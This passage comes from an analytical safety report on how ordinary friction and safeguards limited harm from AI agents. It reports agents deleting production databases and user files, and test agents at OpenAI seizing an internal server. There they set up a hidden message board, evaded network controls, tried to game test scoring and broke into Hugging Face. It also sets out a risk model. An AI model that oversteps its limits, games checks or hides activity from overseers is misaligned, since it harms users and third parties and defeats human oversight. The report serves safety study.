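2. It looked for a credential that would let it do so and found a token in a file that had nothing to do with its task. The token gave full authority over Railway's interface for programs, including the power to delete volumes.
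3. It sent the command to delete the volume. Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation, and nothing restricted the command to the staging environment.

The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using, along with backups. The deletion erased both in about nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

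A cap on the number of calls would not have helped, because the agent needed only one destructive call. Such a cap limits the total harm as follows:

total harm ≤ number of calls allowed × largest harm that one call can do

The Claude Code script deleted one file at a time, so a limit of 1,000 deletions would have kept the loss to 1,000 files. At PocketOS, one deletion removed the whole database and its backups. Even a limit of one volume deletion a day would have allowed that deletion, and the agent had no need to retry. A spending cap would not have stopped it either, since a single call costs almost nothing.

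Other kinds of friction might have worked better. The live database was presumably using the volume, so a rule like the one Windows applies to open files would have blocked the deletion. Railway evidently had no such rule for this call. A one-hour delay would have given Crane time to cancel the deletion, and Railway has since introduced delayed deletion.

Railway's team restored PocketOS's data in about an hour from a separate set of disaster backups on different storage, which the agent couldn't reach, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage, with the data back two days later. The hour probably covers only the restoring itself. While the data was missing, car-rental companies couldn't access their customer records and bookings. Railway kept the backups for disasters, so their use counts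 as recovery and not as incidental friction.

### Exposing an action through errors or an outage

An agent's harmful action may break something that people use or watch. They investigate the error and discover the action, perhaps in time to stop the rest of it. The main example is the overloaded package server at OpenAI in July 2026, which the next section describes.

On a single computer, the symptoms can appear quickly and still be of no help. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex to move some downloaded source code from one drive to another. The user had given the agent full access to the computer because the sandbox got in the way of creating files. Partway through, the agent said it could not find Git, which had been available earlier. The user's desktop icons vanished, and a large downloads folder began to return errors.

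Neither the agent nor the user recognised these as signs of a deletion in progress. The agent acted as if it just didn't know where the missing program was, and searched for it. The user thought Windows had a display fault and restarted the computer. Afterwards the drive had about 420 GB free, up from about 180 GB two days before, so about 240 GB of data had gone. The restart may have accidentally cut the deletion short, though the user doesn't mention this.

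Sometimes the damage an agent causes also stops the agent. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes a cleanup command in which Claude Code listed three project folders and then, by mistake, the user's entire home directory. The command deleted the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords and login tokens, so every application on the computer lost its login. Claude Code could no longer reach its model, so it could do no more harm, and the failure would have been hard to overlook. But this came too late to save the documents, photos and project files, which were gone within seconds. Docker sells software for isolating programs from one another, so it has a commercial interest in stories like this one.

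Some damage produces no error until someone needs the missing data. After the 48,218 files were deleted, Git could still list thousands of file names because its index had survived, as InternetUA explains, but the files' contents were gone. Anyone who checked only the list would have thought the project was intact.

Retries can make an agent's failures harder or easier to notice. When an automatic retry succeeds, it hides the earlier failures and any warning that might have alerted someone. If the request keeps failing, each attempt adds an error to the server's log, and a burst of identical errors is easier to spot than a single one. Once a person understands what is happening, further attempts by the agent can't undo that, but the person still has to stop the agent. Yue knew what OpenClaw was doing while the emails were still disappearing, but she had to get to the computer to stop it.

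### How few such cases are public

Very few public accounts describe a lock, a busy resource or slowness that limited the harm an agent did. The OpenClaw case is the clearest example, though the benefit has to be inferred from the timing. The email usage limit is a weaker example. The Cursor case may have involved a lock, but it would not have protected anything.

Most public reports concern deletions that succeeded. In August 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covered a user who had asked an agent for a backup. Treating the backup as misplaced, the agent tried to remove it and deleted the user's whole profile folder instead. Its reply, "Sorry, typo", helped make the incident a news story. If an open file had blocked the command, the user would have seen an error message at most.

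Companies' own investigations can have the same bias. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI published a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI found that this happened most often when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to change the setting that stores the home directory's location, make a mistake and delete the home directory itself. An investigation that starts from reports of lost files can explain how deletions happen, but it will miss attempts that a lock or a busy disk stopped.

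Friction may have reduced harm in some of these cases without anyone mentioning it. After the Cursor deletion, the user found only fragments of the profile, including Cursor's own folder and AppData, where Windows programs store their settings and working data. The user doesn't give a cause, but running programs tend to keep files open in both folders, which may be why the folders partly survived when the user's documents did not.

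## The overloaded package server at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing overloaded one of its internal servers, and the staff who repaired it discovered that agents had taken control of it. This is the clearest public case of an overload exposing what agents were doing. A week later, agents in the same series of tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

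Most of what is public about the overload comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI also gave access to three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, only one of them from before July 6. Checking OpenAI's report was outside the researchers' remit, so the account of the overload relies on OpenAI's own reporting.

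### A package server becomes a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but kept each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server, which stores ready-made software components and downloads new ones from the internet. The server ran Artifactory, made by JFrog.

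In May, agents in training runs had begun to leave notes for one another on this server, and some had used it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about the notes or understand their importance.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited an unknown flaw in the server and gained administrator rights. They created their own administrator accounts, and by June 29 they could run commands on the server.

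### The alert of June 27 and the outage of July 4

On June 27, a safeguard worked as intended when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop.

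The agents kept using the server heavily, and late on July 4 it became unavailable. While recovering it on July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, storage areas that nobody at OpenAI had created, and add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt server came online early on July 6. OpenAI had removed the login that many research jobs shared, blocked the agents' route to administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

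The server's limited capacity meets all four conditions for incidental friction. The agents had taken control of the server, and the overload led to their losing it. OpenAI ran the server to supply software, and nothing suggests that anyone relied on it to fail if agents misused it. But the overload only interrupted the agents. If the staff had restarted the server without investigating further, the agents' accounts would still have been there. As in the cases of the slow disk and the attentive colleague, friction and human rescue worked together.

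OpenAI doesn't say what its monitoring systems had detected when they raised an alert on July 5, which could weaken this reading. If the alert was about the server being down, the outage led to the discovery. But if the systems had detected the intrusion itself, a safeguard might have exposed the agents that day even without an outage. OpenAI's chronology places the discovery during the recovery work, which suggests that the outage led to it.

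The exposure also came late, after the agents had held administrator rights for eight days. They lost those rights only because they used the server so heavily. A few agents using it lightly might have kept them much longer.

### What followed the repairs

OpenAI approved the restart of its cybersecurity tests on July 7 and then launched tens of thousands of agents. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues reviewed began at about 21:00 UTC that day. Just after midnight, agents reached the public internet through a flaw that the repairs hadn't covered. By the evening of July 8, they had a new message board.

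About 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days, many of them because their assigned task was impossible. They wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could trick the scoring program, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed on the internet. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

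The outage revealed that the agents controlled the package server, but it did not prevent the later attack. It gave OpenAI an interruption of about three days and a reason to investigate. The benefit depended on how much the investigators found and on the decision to restart. The responders closed the route they had discovered, but other flaws remained.

Rebuilding the server also couldn't change what the models had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new message board came from a model whose training overlapped with the weeks when agents were using the old board.

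The repairs kept agents from regaining administrator rights for about eight days, including most of the time they were attacking Hugging Face. Agents tried to regain those rights on July 9 and failed, then succeeded on July 13 through another flaw. The outage prompted OpenAI to install the block, but the block was a safeguard because its purpose was to keep agents from becoming administrators.

### If the server had scaled automatically

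Many online services scale automatically, with software starting extra copies of a server when traffic rises and shutting them down when it falls. If OpenAI had set up the package server this way, the extra copies might have absorbed the agents' traffic on July 4. Nobody would then have needed to recover the server. The agents' administrator accounts would probably have survived July 5, unless a security monitor raised that day's alert. The tests would have continued without a break, and the message board would have kept its contents.

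Events after the rebuild give a rough idea of how long the agents might then have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's chronology lists no second outage, although agents used the new server heavily. The part that had served as the main message board held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on July 20. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. Wijk and colleagues sampled the rest and concluded that over 90% came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

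No outage exposed the agents this time. OpenAI's responders began to uncover their activity on July 19, more than 11 days after the agents regained internet access. The two episodes are not fully comparable, because the rebuilt server may have had more capacity and the agents used it differently.

Automatic scaling might also have failed to keep the original server running, because extra copies help little if they are all waiting for the same database. If scaling had worked, someone might eventually have noticed the higher cost and asked what was causing it.

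Without the outage and the repairs, the attack on Hugging Face would probably still have happened, since it happened despite them. But the agents would have started with administrator rights, a working message board and about three more days of testing.

### A substituted image that no job is known to have used

On July 9, an agent tried to tamper with the software that OpenAI's tests loaded. In ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a target program. The program runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts from a stored copy of the software called an image. The agent got the package server to store its own image under a trusted image's name. If the target's container had started from that image, the agent could have run any command in the container and completed its task.

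OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other job pulled or ran the image. It said a target container could have pulled or run it automatically if the testing system had created or restarted one at that point.

Wijk and colleagues describe what appears to be the same project, as seen in the agents' messages. The agents had built easier versions of their targets and loaded them into the server's cache, its store of recently used files. They then needed a target to reload, so some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to try crashing their own targets, hoping the replacements would come from the cache. An agent that tried this would almost certainly fail its task if the replacement never came. The researchers never saw the plan work and think it plausible that the targets would never have loaded from that cache.

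If they are right, the agents had misunderstood the system, and the failure was an agent error, like a delete command with a mistyped path. If targets did load from the cache, but only at the start of a run, the rarity of restarts was incidental friction, assuming OpenAI had kept restarts rare for convenience or cost. If a restart could have come at any moment but didn't, OpenAI was lucky. Nobody has described a control that stopped the image from running, so the evidence doesn't support attributing the failure to a safeguard.

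Automatically scaling the package server would have made little difference if all its copies shared one cache. Automatically scaling the test targets could have made things worse, because each new target needs an image, and any that requested the trusted name from that cache could have received the agent's version.

### Container resets

The agents worked in their own containers, which sometimes reset without warning. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state, so it lost its recent work and its memory of doing it. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues identified a wave of resets late on July 9 and two larger ones around midnight the following night. OpenAI removed details of the resets' frequency and mechanism from the published version.

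The researchers estimate that the agents lost 3–4% of their activity to resets after finding the message board. This was a small obstacle. By OpenAI's account, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers, and a 4% loss would add only about half an hour to that.

The agents also backed up their notes to the message board, which the resets didn't affect. One agent wrote a program that posted to the board at regular intervals, so that a gap in the posts would show when a reset had happened. By July 13, agents' programs had posted about 1,500 messages to track resets.

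Some agents tried to cause resets on purpose. A reset could erase evidence of cheating from an agent's transcript, and the agents hoped it might also reload a target from the cache. One agent volunteered to try, and its run ended right after the attempt. The others warned against repeating it. The researchers found no case in which an agent succeeded in triggering a reset deliberately.

The resets were a weak form of incidental friction if they came from routine maintenance or recurring faults. Neither investigation describes them as a control against misuse. Weak evidence also suggests that the agents' own tampering caused some of them, which would make those resets agent errors. The agents first blamed a shortage of memory, which more capacity might have fixed, but later saw resets in containers that were using little memory. Automatic scaling might therefore have prevented some of the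 resets or none of them.

Resets also made the incident harder to investigate, because the work an agent lost disappeared from its transcript too. When the researchers traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, two came from periods that a reset had erased.

### The runs that ended on July 12

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the researchers ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The agents that stopped included much of two batches with different starting times, and the researchers hadn't seen any agent mention a shared deadline. They think some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know which, and they didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm it.

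The attack slowed from 7,677 actions on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article based on Hugging Face's reconstruction. The loss of the coordinators may not fully explain the decline, because the agents had also failed to find anything useful about the scoring.

Whether the ending of the runs counts as friction depends on its cause.

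| Possible cause | Classification |
|---|---|
| A time limit that researchers had set to save computing power | Incidental friction |
| A failure of the machines that ran the agents | Luck, or incidental friction if such failures recur |
| Damage from the agents' own tampering | Agent error |
| A person who saw what the agents were doing and stopped them | Human rescue, or a safeguard if watching them was that person's job |

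OpenAI's chronology mentions no intervention before July 19, which makes the last explanation unlikely. There is no sign that the package server's capacity mattered, so automatic scaling would probably have changed nothing.

The agents still running could do serious damage without the coordinators. On July 12 and 13, they collected more of Hugging Face's credentials, entered its internal network and copied source code.

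### Controls that held and controls that failed

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion deliberately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. On July 13 it locked out the remaining agents, although activity had already fallen by then. Some of its other controls had limited the attack earlier. For example, when an agent that controlled one server tried to read the wider system's secrets, Hugging Face's permissions blocked it.

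One of the agents still active on July 13 began receiving error 503, "service unavailable". It reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. If the error came from the lockout, as Wijk and colleagues' account suggests, the agent had mistaken a safeguard for incidental friction.

OpenAI's own controls were less effective. On July 9, its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent went through the package server instead. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it depended on this shared server, which did.

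OpenAI was also running the tests without the automatic reviewer that it offers to customers. It later applied that reviewer to a set of runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

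The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

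OpenAI is now building tools that can halt an entire category of tests at once. It also expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its reasoning monitors was a false alarm. If the same rule had applied to the June 27 network alert, the run would probably have stopped a week before the server failed.

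## Separating what an agent attempts from what its environment allows

An agent that has never deleted another team's folder may never have tried, or it may have tried fifty times and failed because someone always had the files open on the server. Counting only deletions doesn't distinguish these cases, although in the second the agent becomes dangerous as soon as people close the files.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes measuring how often an agent attempts an out-of-scope action separately from how often such an attempt takes effect. Bouke combines the two rates in a formula for the risk over a whole run. Most of the published incident reports and safety tests that Bouke checked don't record these rates.

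### Attempt rate and yield

The chance that an out-of-scope action takes effect at a given step is

e = a × b

where a is the attempt rate, the chance that the agent tries an out-of-scope action at that step, and b is the yield, the chance that such an attempt takes effect. If an agent tries to delete atlas-old at one step in 50, a is 0.02. If one such attempt in 20 would succeed, b is 0.05, and e is 0.001, or one step in a thousand.

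Bouke counts any action aimed at something outside the operator's limits, whatever the agent believes. In some tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. An attack on a real company would count even in those tests.

The yield depends on everything that can stop an attempt once the agent has made it, including safeguards, incidental friction, luck and some of the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the safeguards on the shared server stop half of all attempts to delete other teams' folders, and open files and overloads happen to stop nine in ten of the rest. The yield is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, but without the friction it would be 0.5. Someone who measured only the yield couldn't tell how much of the protection was deliberate.

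### The risk over a whole run

A risk of one in a thousand per step adds up when an agent takes hundreds of steps. How far it adds up depends on how soon the run ends for some other reason. Bouke allows for three other endings, each with its own chance at every step:

- s, the chance that the agent completes its task within scope
- g, the chance that it stops safely, by reporting that the task is impossible or by handing it to a person
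- d, the chance that a monitor stops it from outside

The total chance that the run ends at a given step is h = s + g + e + d. Statisticians describe such endings as competing hazards, because whichever comes first rules out the others. If all these chances stay the same from step to step, the cumulative risk over K steps is

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

where F(K) is the chance that an out-of-scope action takes effect within K steps. The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended in any way by step K, and e / h is the share of endings that are out-of-scope effects. To derive the formula, note that an effect at step t requires the run to survive the first t − 1 steps, which has a chance of (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, and then to end in an effect, which has a chance of e. Adding up these products for steps 1 to K gives F(K). If the chances vary between steps, the same sum works with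 a different value at each step.

Take an agent with an attempt rate of 0.02 and a safe-stop chance of 0.02 a step. It can't complete its task within scope and no monitor is watching, so s and d are zero. With a yield of 0.05, the risk over 100 steps is

F(100) = (0.001 / 0.021) × (1 − 0.979¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.048 × 0.88 ≈ 4%

With a yield of 0.5, it is

F(100) = (0.01 / 0.03) × (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.333 × 0.95 ≈ 32%

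| Yield (b) | Chance of an effect per step (e) | Risk over 100 steps | Risk with no step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 49.2% | 50% |

The agent's attempt rate is the same in every row. An operator who accepts a 5% risk per run could let this agent work without a step limit at a yield of 0.05, but would have to stop it after five steps at a yield of 0.5.

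Safe stopping matters about as much. If the agent never stopped by itself, the risk over 100 steps would be 9.5% at the lower yield and 63% at the higher one. The environment can also prevent an agent from stopping. According to Bouke, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task in a January 2026 test, but a misconfiguration made the abort command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, but the misconfiguration left it no chance of stopping.

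Friction sometimes works through something other than the yield. A spending cap that ends the run lowers K. An outage that leads staff to discover and stop an agent, as at OpenAI, works more like d. The formula doesn't capture the effect of a slow disk that saves half a folder from deletion, because F(K) is only the chance that some effect occurs, and deleting one file counts as one effect just as deleting 48,218 does.

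### Blocked attempts in public reports and tests

To see whether anyone could estimate these quantities from public evidence, Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Each incident needed a primary source, such as the developer's own report. Each evaluation had to test an agent acting over more than one step and measure something relevant, such as unauthorised actions or whether the agent stops when a task is impossible. Bouke asked the same list of questions about each one.

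In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. Nineteen involved open internet access from a system that was supposed to be isolated. The other two incidents were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. By Bouke's coding, then, the list includes no attempt on a real system that the environment stopped completely. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in a deployed product, so the list also provides little evidence about ordinary office servers.

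Incident reports, like the public accounts of deleted files, are more likely to cover attempts that succeeded, so 20 in 22 should not be read as the rate at which environments let attempts through. Bouke found that the reports included neither the number of attempts before the successful one nor the number that failed.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose developers write up every out-of-scope attempt that succeeds, but only one in 100 of those that fail. If 100 attempts succeed and 1,000 fail, the public will see 100 reports of successes and 10 of failures. Successes make up 91% of the reports, the same share as 20 out of 22, although the true yield is only 9%. If developers never write up a failure, every report will describe a success, however low the yield is.

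A few reports do give a total. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test runs in July 2026, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. That is a rough rate of 16 per 100 runs. The yield is harder to work out. The institute describes the agents' attempts as unsuccessful and knows of no real-world harm, yet Bouke includes the case among the 20 in which the environment allowed an effect. Both descriptions can be right, because the agents reached the real internet but failed to do what they attempted there. The yield was high if reaching the internet counts as an effect, but zero if only known harm counts.

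Researchers can record every attempt in an evaluation, so evaluations should be more informative. Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or breaches of the task's rules, but only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, 11 fully and 12 partly. Twenty-six released at least some step-by-step records of what the agents did. Bouke judged that the records from nine of these were enough to estimate both a and b, though eight of the nine would need relabelling first.

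*Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) came closest. It gave agents short queues of office work, such as refunds and invoices. Each queue included one item that the agent could complete only by using a forbidden tool. According to Bouke, the study released all 840 runs and recorded both attempted and completed uses of forbidden tools. It didn't record safe stopping, so even this study doesn't provide data for every term in the formula.

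The count of 23 is approximate. Bouke recorded a "no" when a paper didn't mention blocked attempts, so some of those tests may have logged them anyway. When a second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations, the two readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on questions such as whether a test distinguished blocked attempts. The evaluations also measure steps in 17 units, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, and an attempt rate per tool call can't be compared directly with one per minute.

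### Studies that recorded blocked attempts

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, set out to measure attempts and effects separately. They gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, a tool for moving money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. The researchers ran each prompt without the tool, then in a "hard world" that blocked forbidden transfers, then in a "soft world" that allowed them. On prompts that required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the hard world. The researchers reported a completed violation rate of 41% in the soft world.

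These figures come from different runs, but Bouke treats them as a and a × b from the same runs, which would make the yield 50%. The soft world let every violation through, so its yield should have been 100%. It's unclear why the same model would attempt only half as many violations there.

The 50% yield may be an average of two very different results. Yu and colleagues report 50 runs for each type of prompt in each world, but a sample of 100 for this comparison, which suggests that they combined the two worlds. If 41 of the 50 runs broke the rules in each world, there were 82 violations in total, and only the 41 in the soft world went through. The yield would then be zero in the hard world and 100% in the soft one, as the researchers had programmed it. The paper doesn't confirm this, but until someone explains the figures, 50% isn't safe to use as a measured yield.

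The high attempt rate is more informative, because someone who looked only at completed transfers in the hard world would have seen a perfect record even though Llama tried to break the rules in most runs. The attempt rate also varied with the prompt and the model. On plain prompts, Llama broke the rules in 63% of runs and Mistral in none. On prompts that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama broke them in 85% of runs and Mistral in 76%. Both models are much less capable than those companies now use as agents, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

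*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 12 coding agents using current models on 89 realistic programming tasks under three levels of security policy. The setup was released as Boundary-Bench. The strictest policy limited internet access to about 200 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Of the 2,051 trials under this policy with complete logs, 675 (33%) contained at least one blocked action. In total, the agents ran into 5,800 blocks, nine-tenths of them on internet access.

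This figure is a share of whole trials, so it differs from the attempt rate, which is a share of steps. It also differs from the yield because the researchers counted only actions that the policy blocked, so an agent that got around the policy would not have added to the count. Many of the blocked actions were harmless in themselves, such as downloading software from a website that wasn't on the list of allowed sites. Nobody had told the agents about the policy, so they learned of each limit only when an ordinary error message appeared.

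Other researchers have fixed the yield by design to isolate what the agent attempts. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated office and technical jobs. They varied whether the agent could carry out an out-of-scope action and whether it could still see the instructions that forbade it. In half the runs, compaction had removed those instructions, as it did before OpenClaw cleared Summer Yue's inbox.

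| | Agent can carry out the forbidden action | Agent can't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still sees its limits | 9.3% of runs | 0% |
| Agent has lost sight of its limits | 55% of runs | 0% |

Each figure is the share of 300 runs in which an out-of-scope action took effect. The right-hand column shows what e = a × b predicts when the environment allows no out-of-scope actions: an agent that has forgotten its limits gets the same perfect score as one that remembers them. When the out-of-scope action was available, the environment did not block it, so the rise from 9.3% to 55% comes from agents attempting it more often.

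Some test designers now routinely record attempts separately from effects. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), which tests how computer-operating agents respond to hostile instructions, reports both an attempt rate and a success rate. *AgentEval* (2026) stores what an agent requested separately from what changed. In one run, an agent submitted a request to close a support ticket under the wrong name. The system refused, nothing changed, and the agent then made the request correctly. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts attempts to reach protected files and networks whether or not they succeed, which measures what the agent attempts but not what its environment allows.

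The blocks in these studies were mostly deliberate. Yu and colleagues programmed theirs, and those in Boundary-Bench came from a security policy based on common company rules. Because these blocks are safeguards, their frequency doesn't show how often a locked file or an overloaded server would have stopped the same agents. Boundary-Bench may still be a fair guide to how agents react to friction, since its agents saw the same kind of bare error that those obstacles produce. Neither study measured friction itself, which would require leaving the ordinary locks, queues and quotas of a working system in place and recording which of them stopped each attempt.

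### Where the separation breaks down

The equation e = a × b is true by definition, because the chance of a successful attempt is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Bouke warns against treating a as a measure of the agent and b as a measure of the environment, because the attempt rate (a) depends partly on the environment and the yield (b) depends partly on the agent.

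The impossible tasks at OpenAI show how the environment can affect the attempt rate. The agents' test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Bouke calculates from this that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task there as a solved one. Boundary-Bench found a similar pattern. Under its strictest policy, 68% of trials contained a blocked action on tasks that the policy made impossible, compared with 14% on tasks whose standard solution still worked.

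The agent affects the yield because it chooses which action to attempt. On the same Windows server, an agent that closes the program using a file before deleting the file will have a higher yield than one that tries to delete it right away. A company that measures b with one model therefore can't assume that the next model will have the same b.

This limits what the worked example can prove. It raises the yield from 0.05 to 0.5 and leaves the attempt rate at 0.02, but a real change to a server might alter both. If the attempt rate also fell by half, the risk over 100 steps would be 18% instead of 32%. If it doubled, the risk would be 49%. The risk rises from 4% in both cases, but the change in yield alone is not enough to predict by how much.

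The formula with constant chances also assumes that each step is independent of earlier ones, but what agents attempt depends on what happened before. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of a tool that checks agents' commands, one small model attempted each refused action about 1.9 times when the tool gave no reason and 1.4 times when it did. In Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of blocked internet requests went to a destination already blocked in the same trial, although some of these were automatic retries by ordinary software. Blocks that looked final, such as a read-only disk error, led to no repeats. A block can also lead an agent to take a permitted action instead, as happened after 12 of 13 blocked requests in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026).

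The obstacles aren't independent from one step to the next either, since an open file can block many retries in a row, while an overload often clears after a few. The same average of 0.05 can therefore reflect very different situations, as a few variations on the worked example show.

| Assumption | Risk over 100 steps when b = 0.05 | When b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 4.2% | 31.7% |
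| The agent makes three quick tries each time, each with a fresh chance of success | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| The environment blocks either every attempt in a run or none | 2.5% | 24.6% |

The second row resembles a busy server. The third resembles a file that someone keeps open, and therefore locked, for the whole run, so a yield of 0.05 means that the file is closed in one run out of 20. The higher yield raises the risk under every assumption, but at the same average yield, a file locked for the whole run protects better than a busy server.

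The same problem arises with several agents. If N agents work independently, the chance that at least one causes an out-of-scope effect is 1 − (1 − F(K))ᴺ. For ten agents like the one in the worked example, that is 35% at a yield of 0.05 and 98% at a yield of 0.5. But agents on one server usually aren't independent, because they meet the same obstacles. Suppose each of the ten is tidying a different folder, and one indexing program keeps the files in every folder open on 19 days out of 20. The chance that at least one agent deletes something on a given day is about 5%, but on a day when the program isn't running, about five of the ten will succeed.

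## When an obstacle makes an agent more dangerous

The common-sense argument that friction makes agents safer has four premises:

1. Agents sometimes attempt harmful actions.
2. Locks, outages, caps and other ordinary obstacles stop some of these attempts.
3. After an obstacle stops an agent, the agent gives up or does something harmless.
4. The obstacles don't get in the way of the agent's safe options.

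If all four are true, friction can only reduce harm. The third is the weakest, because an agent with a task to finish has reason to look for another route when one is blocked.

Suppose the agent on the shared server has to free 50 gigabytes and plans to delete its own team's temporary files. An antivirus scan has locked those files, so the deletion fails. The agent looks for something else about the right size and finds atlas-old, the other team's folder. In this case the lock protected nothing. Without it, the agent would have left atlas-old alone.

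### When agents can't finish a task

Agents often continue tasks they can't complete. Bouke cites a test called FeasiGen, which removes a tool the task needs and records whether the agent recognises the problem. On 1,036 such tasks, nine models wrongly continued 23.5% to 73.9% of the time.

An agent that carries on after being blocked usually does no harm. In Boundary-Bench, the test of coding agents under strict security policies, many blocked agents ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions. So the third premise probably holds most of the time, but the exceptions can be serious.

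On May 8, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training had to complete a spreadsheet using material from several Google Drive links, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent attacked the internal package server, one of the few tools it had. It tried to make the server fetch outside material for it, a technique called server-side request forgery. The attack failed but accidentally left a file on the server.

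Four days later, an agent with a similar task needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. The next day, other agents probing the server began to find such notes, which grew into the first message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through server-side request forgery, partly by using information from the board. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed in July.

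The block on internet access was a safeguard, and it held on May 8. But the task unintentionally required internet access. If the files had been available, the agent would have had no obvious reason to attack the server.

An obstacle can also appear partway through a task. Bouke describes an Anthropic research model whose practice target expired after 24 hours, which left its exercise with no solution. The model broke into a computer unrelated to the exercise, and stopped its attack when it realised this. At PocketOS, the agent decided to delete a volume after it encountered a credential mismatch.

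An agent's mistaken belief that its task is impossible may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Bouke quotes the institute as saying that a badly configured prompt had led the agent in some runs to believe that no solution existed.

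Agents also exceed their limits when they could finish the task without doing so. Of Bouke's 22 incidents, six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits, and three involved tasks that it could. Nine reports don't give enough information to tell. The other four fit neither group neatly, and two readers agreed on this question only 55% of the time. The incidents therefore can't show how much an impossible task adds to the risk.

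### Where the ratio of 47 comes from

Bouke's ratio of about 47, mentioned earlier, compares how often never-solved tasks and other tasks came up on the agents' message board. It follows from OpenAI's figures of 198 never-solved tasks out of 898, which made up 93% of the tasks discussed. If D is the number of tasks discussed, then

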